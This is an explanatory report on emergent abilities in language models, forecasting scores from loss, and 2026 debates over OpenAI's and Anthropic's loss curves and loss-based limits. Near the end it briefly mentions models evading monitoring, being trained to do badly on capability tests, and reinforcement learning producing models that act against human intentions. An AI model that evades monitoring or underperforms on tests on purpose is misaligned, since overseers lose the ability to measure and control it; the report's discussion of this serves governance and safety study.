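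They next examined published scores for other model families on BIG-bench. They looked for possible jumps by dividing the range of a model family's scores by the typical change in score between neighbouring model sizes. At most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics showed any. In a list of jumps that Wei had annotated by hand, more than 92% appeared under multiple-choice grading or exact string matching. LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when the team rescored the tasks with the Brier score. The 92% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many BIG-bench tasks use those two metrics. If most do, most jumps would appear under them whatever the cause. Chance may also explain some of the jumps, since at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families give nearly 90,000 combinations in which one could appear.

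For the last test, the team deliberately produced jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. Small networks that compress and reconstruct photographs made steadily smaller errors as they grew. Counting only the reconstructions with an error below a cutoff made this steady improvement look like a sudden ability. Transformers that classified handwritten characters showed a similar jump when a sequence counted as correct only if every character in it was labelled correctly. These experiments prove that a metric can make smooth progress look like a jump, but they can't show that metrics created all the jumps in language models. The paper explicitly allows that some may be real.

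### Whether the jumps are real

The dispute mixes three claims: that an ability really appears suddenly, that some smooth metric shows gradual progress before it appears, and that someone could have predicted it from smaller models. Schaeffer and colleagues gave good evidence of gradual progress on the tasks they rescored. A jump in correct answers can still be real when a smoother metric shows gradual progress, and finding that progress afterwards is easier than using it to forecast.

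Wei replied in the blog post *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* (2023) that users often need an exactly correct answer. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and partial credit for 37 measures little of value. In *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), on the blog Windows on Theory, Boaz Barak compared the question to an athlete training to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jump height grows steadily, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises abruptly. Long chains of reasoning are similar because one wrong step can spoil the whole answer. On this view, the metric causes the sharp curve but also reflects what the task requires.

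Some jumps also remain when the metric is changed. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese, and tested them about every 43 billion tokens. When they plotted scores against loss, models of different sizes fell on the same curve. On eight of the twelve tests, scores improved from the start. On the other four, which were MMLU, the Chinese exam test C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of a set of maths word problems, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 nats.

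The team repeated the MMLU and C-Eval measurements using the probability of the right answer and the Brier score, and the threshold remained. The Brier score improved before the threshold, as Schaeffer's argument would suggest. But a model that gives each of four options a probability of 25% gets a Brier score of 0.75, and the models did no better than that until they reached the threshold. Their scores had improved before then only because they stopped giving high probabilities to wrong answers. A smoothly improving Brier score is therefore weak evidence of a growing ability. The threshold of 2.2 applies only to this training text and tokenizer, and the team didn't try continuous metrics on the maths problems.

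Other evidence comes from single training runs. In grokking, a small network learning modular division goes from chance to perfect accuracy on new examples long after it has mastered its training examples. Barak and his co-authors found that networks learning parity (whether a sum of selected bits is odd or even) improved abruptly in both error and loss, while the weights on the relevant bits grew gradually. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous breaks in several continuous measures, including vocabulary and word length. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. However, sudden learning within a run doesn't by itself produce a jump between finished models of different sizes, because the smaller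 model may improve just as suddenly a little later in its training.

### Variation between training runs

Published scaling curves usually have one model at each size. For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small Transformers at each size, changing only the random seed, which sets a network's starting parameters and the order of its training data. They trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes the runs split into two clusters, depending on whether the model had learned to handle longer numbers. The share of successful runs rose gradually as the models grew, but the most common result jumped from failure to success when the successful cluster became the larger one. A researcher with one run per size could therefore see a smooth curve or a sudden leap, depending on the seed.

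The clusters remained when the team replaced exact accuracy with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer. The ability was therefore close to all-or-nothing in each run, while the probability of acquiring it changed gradually with size. No run succeeded with fewer than three layers, or with fewer than two attention heads per layer. Most runs succeeded only at much larger sizes, so a curve based on single runs could greatly overstate how large a model needs to be.

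To test this on real language models without repeatedly training them from scratch, Zhao and colleagues replaced the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5 models with random values, then trained the models further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. With 10% MMLU questions, runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter model split into one cluster near 0% accuracy and another at 25% or above. Every run of the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached at least about 25%. The failed runs scored far below guessing because they had not learned to answer in the multiple-choice format. Loss on the MMLU answers showed the same split, but the general training loss formed a single smooth cluster.

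This suggests that some of MMLU's jump comes from models learning the format rather than gaining knowledge. Du and colleagues thought the difficulty of the questions was a likelier explanation, because their models improved smoothly on a reading test with a similar format. Zhao's experiments used toy tasks and partly erased models, so they do not show how much chance matters in a full-scale run. If chance matters there too, a forecast would have to give a probability of success, and estimating that directly would take many expensive runs.

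### Whether anyone could have predicted them

Wei and colleagues had already looked for gradual progress in their 2022 paper. On six BIG-bench tasks, the loss on the correct answers improved even among small models that scored near chance. This improvement did not let them predict where scores would jump. For transcribing words from phonetic symbols, the loss curve itself had a large kink. Wei later wrote that a smooth substitute metric would be very valuable if it could predict exact success, but that he had seen no substantial evidence that any did.

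The formula p^k can forecast performance on a task only if we know which steps the task requires and how reliable the model will be at each. The steps are clear for arithmetic, but Barak argued that for many real tasks, nobody knows how to break the problem into predictable parts until a person or model has solved it.

Thresholds in loss raise a similar difficulty. If an ability appears below a loss of η, and the loss of models trained on a fixed amount of data follows a power law with a floor, L = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α, then Du's result gives the number of parameters a model needs:

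$$N \geq N_0\,(\eta - L_\infty)^{-1/\alpha}$$

This turns a loss forecast into a forecast of when the ability will appear, but the loss threshold η is known only after some model has crossed it. Du and colleagues concluded that one could not predict η by extrapolating from the scores of models with higher loss.

Looking inside a network can sometimes give earlier warning. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) describes 30 small Transformers that were identical except for their random seeds. Each suddenly acquired induction, the ability to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. An attention component that looks back at the previous token formed first, and when it formed almost perfectly predicted the order in which the networks acquired induction. The warning typically came about 15% of the training run in advance. A forecasting rule based on this component gave prediction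 intervals that contained the actual result in 19 of 20 runs on two new set-ups. But in an artificial language where looking back one token was useful for other reasons, the rule gave a false alarm in all ten runs in which induction could not form. Adding more of the known mechanism to the rule removed the false alarms. The method only works if researchers already understand how a network performs the skill, which they rarely do for abilities of practical interest.

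Multiple-choice tests pose a more specific obstacle, because the steps that turn loss into a score weaken its correlation with training compute. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, examined these steps in five model families on twelve benchmarks. They converted the log probability of the correct answer to a probability, divided it by the total probability of all the listed options, and recorded whether the correct option had the highest probability. At each step, they measured how strongly the result for each question correlated with compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the correlation for the log probability was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. After the division by the listed options, this fell to about 40% of questions, and the final step to accuracy weakened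 the correlations further.

Multiple-choice accuracy is hard to predict from loss because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.4 on a question with four choices. If it spreads the other 0.6 evenly, each wrong option gets 0.2 and the model answers correctly. If it puts 0.5 on one wrong option, it answers incorrectly. The loss is the same in both cases, because cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the correct text. In the models the team measured, the probabilities of both correct and wrong options usually rose with compute, but for any given probability on the correct option, those of the wrong options varied by several orders of magnitude. Averaging over many questions does not remove the problem, since a shift between two wrong options matters only when one of them is close to beating the right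 answer.

This weakens the 2023 paper's advice to use continuous metrics for forecasting. The Brier score is continuous, but it also depends on the wrong options, and switching to it did not restore the lost correlation. The 2024 team suggested forecasting the probability of every wrong option on every question, but did not yet know whether such forecasts would be accurate enough. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) found that average loss also leaves out useful information about how a model's errors are spread across tokens, and that a forecasting program did better when given individual token probabilities.

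## From predicted loss to predicted abilities

A developer can forecast a planned model's test score in two ways. The direct method plots the scores of small models against their training compute and extends the curve, as OpenAI did for GPT-4's coding results. The two-stage method predicts the loss from compute and then converts that loss into a score. Typical formulas are

$$L = E + A\,C^{-\alpha}, \qquad \text{score} = c + \frac{m-c}{1+e^{k(L-L_0)}}$$

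Here c is the score from guessing, m is the highest possible score, and L₀ is the loss at which the score is halfway between c and m. The second formula gives an S-shaped curve whose steepness depends on k.

### Direct and two-stage forecasts

In the two-stage method, any model with a known loss can help fit the second curve, including existing models. Meta used the method to forecast how its largest Llama 3 model would do on the ARC Challenge science questions. It fitted the second curve to its older Llama 2 models as well as its small test runs, and the forecast was slightly too low.

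A small error in the predicted loss can become a large error in the predicted score. Suppose a score climbs most of the way from 25% to 100% while the loss falls by 0.3 nats around a midpoint of 2 nats. Meta's researchers found that the losses predicted by Chinchilla's formula were off by 2.34% on average. Near the midpoint, an error of that size would put the predicted score off by about 16 percentage points. The method also assumes that two models with the same loss will get the same score.

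In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) examined the second stage using existing results for 46 tasks. Scores on only 18 of them (39%) improved predictably as the loss fell. On the others, scores got worse, changed direction, jumped suddenly or showed no clear trend. Seemingly harmless changes to the experimental setup could also change the trend completely.

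Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2026) were more successful with the direct method. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, they trained models with up to 17 billion parameters on up to 350 billion tokens. At a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, the negative logarithm of accuracy on several popular benchmarks followed a simple power law in compute. OpenAI had found the same kind of relation for GPT-4's pass rates. The direct fit extrapolated better than the two-stage method.

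Differences between the experiments explain much of this contrast. Krajewski's team trained its own models consistently, so compute was nearly the only thing that changed along each curve. Lourie's team reused runs that differed in training text and in the ratio of tokens to parameters, and some of those models were too small to beat chance on the harder tasks. It also counted every task separately, whereas popular benchmarks tend to be ones on which models improve steadily. The 39% therefore describes one collection of tasks and models, and a company that keeps one training recipe and tests familiar skills should do better. Neither study covers models that learn to reason after pretraining through reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers.

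### OpenAI's loss curve

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which reports the losses of the company's base models since GPT-3.5. Base models have been through pretraining but not post-training. OpenAI measured their log-perplexity, another name for cross-entropy loss, on a fixed set of code from its own codebase that it had kept out of the training data.

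overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives about 0.904 for GPT-4o and about 0.876 for the much larger GPT-4.5. Pachocki wrote that a later model, at about 0.76, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that the metric uses natural logarithms. A loss of 0.99 therefore means that the model gave the correct tokens a geometric mean probability of 37%, and a loss of 0.76 means 47%.

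METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, analysed the 13 released models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two connected straight lines to the models' losses by release date. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reported that METR put the range at four to ten times, depending on how it fitted the trend.

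The range is wide partly because a straight line fits the earlier period poorly. The drop of 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 would have taken more than three and a half years at the fitted rate, but OpenAI released the two models about a year apart. GPT-4o came out another year later and improved on GPT-4 by less than 0.01. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), thezvi notes that GPT-5.2 was still close to GPT-4 almost three years after GPT-4's release, and that the steady improvement began with GPT-5.3.

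This curve plots loss against time, whereas a scaling law relates loss to compute, parameters or data. Suppose a company increases its training compute tenfold each year and its models follow Kaplan's compute law exactly. The loss then falls by 11% a year. If the company switches to a hundredfold increase each year, the loss falls by 21% a year, and a plot against dates shows a sharp break even though every model is still on the same power law. Better training methods or better data could also steepen the curve. The break therefore neither refutes nor confirms a scaling law. Raschka asked for the same plot with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would distinguish faster growth in compute from the other causes.

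Compute alone may not fully explain what changed. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports Sam McCandlish of Anthropic as saying that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and often far less. Some of these models were the most capable of their time. If OpenAI's recent models are similar, much of their improvement came from using compute more efficiently.

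### Why the curve steepened

One explanation is that OpenAI's pretraining gains arrived late. For much of 2024 and 2025, developers put most of their effort into reinforcement learning and reasoning models, and thezvi attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 to work after pretraining. If pretraining improvements built up and reached released models only in 2026, the loss would first stay flat and then fall quickly. The long-run rate would then lie between METR's two slopes, and extending the steeper line would overestimate future progress.

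Anthropic's curve gives this explanation some support. After Anthropic published it in December, METR found that Anthropic's loss also seemed to fall faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. METR thought part of the difference might come from the earlier years, when OpenAI's loss was fairly flat and Anthropic's kept falling.

The philosopher Toby Ord suggested that the shape of OpenAI's curve may be a measurement artifact. OpenAI acknowledges that its held-out dataset is small, and a small sample of one company's code may be unusually sensitive to changes in training. Thezvi doubts that this explains the curve but does not rule it out.

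OpenAI's switch to a tokenizer with a larger vocabulary in GPT-4o is another possible source of error. Tokens in a larger vocabulary tend to be longer, so the same text has fewer of them and each is harder to predict. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 90 nats. If one tokenizer splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 90, the losses per token are 0.9 and 1.0, a larger gap than the one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If OpenAI did not correct for the change, GPT-4o and its successors would look worse relative to GPT-4 than they were, which would flatten the early part of the curve. The change came nearly two years before the break, so it can't by itself explain why the loss fell so quickly in 2026.

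Ord also pointed out that recent models are trained with more focus on code, so their loss on code may fall faster than their loss on other text. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tested a similar idea on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Losses on code, web text and miscellaneous data were strongly correlated, and using one rather than another hardly changed the results. Ord's concern is therefore less likely to be the main explanation, but OpenAI's training data may have shifted towards code more than those models' data did.

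METR found that neither its own capability index nor the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark results into one score, changed trend when the loss began to fall faster. Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggested a reason in a METR research note that Techkoll describes. Models also differ in how well they use extra output, such as long written reasoning, and both indexes let models write a lot before answering. Scores could therefore rise while the loss stayed flat, and a later fall in loss need not make them rise faster. METR offered this as a hypothesis and had reviewed it less thoroughly than its usual research.

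### Models with equal loss and unequal ability

Jared Kaplan, the lead author of the 2020 scaling-law paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki in December 2026 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's loss curve and argued that loss doesn't reflect progress from reinforcement learning. He cited models with nearly the same loss but very different scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal capability index.

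The table combines the AECI scores that oaoage reports from Kaplan's reply with the public ECI scores in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Claude 3.6 Sonnet is a common name for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Model | Log-perplexity | AECI | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | not given | 118.6 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | not given | 125.8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.3 |
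| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 | 134.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 | 141.6 |

Epoch AI's scores show the same pattern as Anthropic's, so Kaplan's argument does not depend on his company's choice of index. The loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 while ECI rose by about 7 points, but between GPT-4o and o3 a fall of 0.002 came with a rise of about 18 points. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored nearly 10 points lower, and Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges for the two scores do not overlap.

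Reinforcement learning explains most of these gaps. It taught models such as o1 and o3 to write out long chains of reasoning, try different approaches and check their work. Developers measure pretraining loss before this stage begins, so the base model's loss does not reflect these gains. The scores also reflect extra computation when answering, since Epoch AI tested o1 and o3 at high reasoning settings and gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet up to 64,000 tokens for its reasoning.

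Loss remains informative when models have had similar post-training. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 is a reasoning model, and GPT-4.5 has the lower loss and the higher score. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool and says it can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. Anthropic's curve also includes three internal models from August, September and November 2026. 机器之心 reports that the November model had a much lower loss than its predecessors and scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model.

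The table leaves out loss values for the Claude models because they can't be meaningfully compared with OpenAI's. Each company measures loss on its own code, with its own tokenizer, and code that is easier to predict gives every model a lower loss. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's advice to compare only the shapes of the two curves. Even that comparison is rough, because the same improvement in a model may lower its loss by different amounts on different code. A fair comparison would require measuring loss per character or byte, instead of per token, on the same text, which no company had trained on.

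Abilities can also start improving faster while pretraining loss barely changes. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. OpenAI's pretraining loss was almost flat at the time, so a forecaster who had only that loss curve would have missed the acceleration. In a later post in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), nostalgebraist looked at the companies separately and found one speed-up for each, with the slope of the trend roughly doubling for OpenAI in 2024 and for Anthropic in late 2025. The post suggests that large-scale reinforcement learning may have caused both speed-ups, reaching Anthropic later, although many people credit Anthropic's to coding agents that help its researchers.

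### How much ability can grow at a fixed loss

Ivanov estimated how quickly models improve when their loss does not. The sample was 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Ivanov adjusted each base model's log-perplexity for differences between tokenizers and fitted the equation

$$\text{ECI} = a + b \times \text{log-perplexity} + d \times \text{release date}$$

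The coefficient d, the yearly improvement among models with the same loss, was 6.9 points, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so progress at a fixed loss was 52% as fast, with an interval of 35 to 75%. If this carried over to the leading companies, a limit on loss would cut the speed of progress by at most about half.

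Ivanov is unsure that the 52% estimate would carry over to developers facing a limit on loss. None in the sample did, and a developer that did would probably move people and compute into post-training, which could speed up progress there. The sample is also small. The estimate lay within the error bars of every variation on the method that Ivanov tried, but drastic changes, such as using only one developer's models, could move it more than the minor ones did. The equation fit well, explaining 90% of the variation in scores, but a good fit is not evidence of how developers would behave under a limit.

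The estimate may also be too low because it leaves out the large gain from adding reasoning, since every model in the sample was already a reasoning model. The three Claude Sonnet models gained 10 AECI points in eight months at nearly constant loss, or about 15 points a year, more than twice Ivanov's figure. A new post-training method as important as reasoning could produce another such jump without lowering the loss.

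### Loss as a basis for limits on development

Pachocki published the losses to support his proposal that AI companies adopt common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models' behaviour well enough. He regards pretraining as the main source of a model's intelligence, and other techniques as ways of harnessing it. A model has to find patterns in text to predict it well, and better predictions allow the text to be compressed further. On this view, loss tracks general progress better than any collection of tests does.

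A limit on loss is better than a limit on compute in one respect, because it covers models that improve through more efficient training. thezvi reports that a METR researcher who writes as Tenobrus made this point because efficiency seems to account for a large part of recent progress. But both limits share the weakness of focusing on pretraining. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, had already warned that governments were basing their rules on the scale of pretraining just as companies turned to having models reason when they answer.

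Kaplan objected to basing a limit on loss. Loss does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning, so a limit of 0.89 on OpenAI's scale would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Companies could also make a model's loss look worse without making the model weaker, for instance by changing its training. Ivanov gives the extreme case of a model that never produces the letter Z. It gives Z a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite on any text that contains one, but it could still be extremely capable.

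His third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against human intentions. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report on the reply, says that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and add three others: a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These relate more directly to the dangers that the limits are meant to address, but they are harder to measure than loss, and a company could train a model to do badly on such tests.

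Any limit on loss also requires someone to choose a number, and it is not clear how anyone could know which number matters. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his warnings about advanced AI, said in response to OpenAI's graph that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki could link a loss of 0.76 to breakthroughs in mathematics only after the model had produced them. Du and colleagues likewise identified the threshold of 2.2 nats for exam questions only after models had shown the ability to answer them.

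In his one forecast of this kind, Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. From 0.76, OpenAI would reach that range in about five or six months at METR's recent rate, or in roughly three years at the earlier one. But he didn't list the abilities he expects, so reaching it would test the forecast of loss much more clearly than the forecast of abilities.
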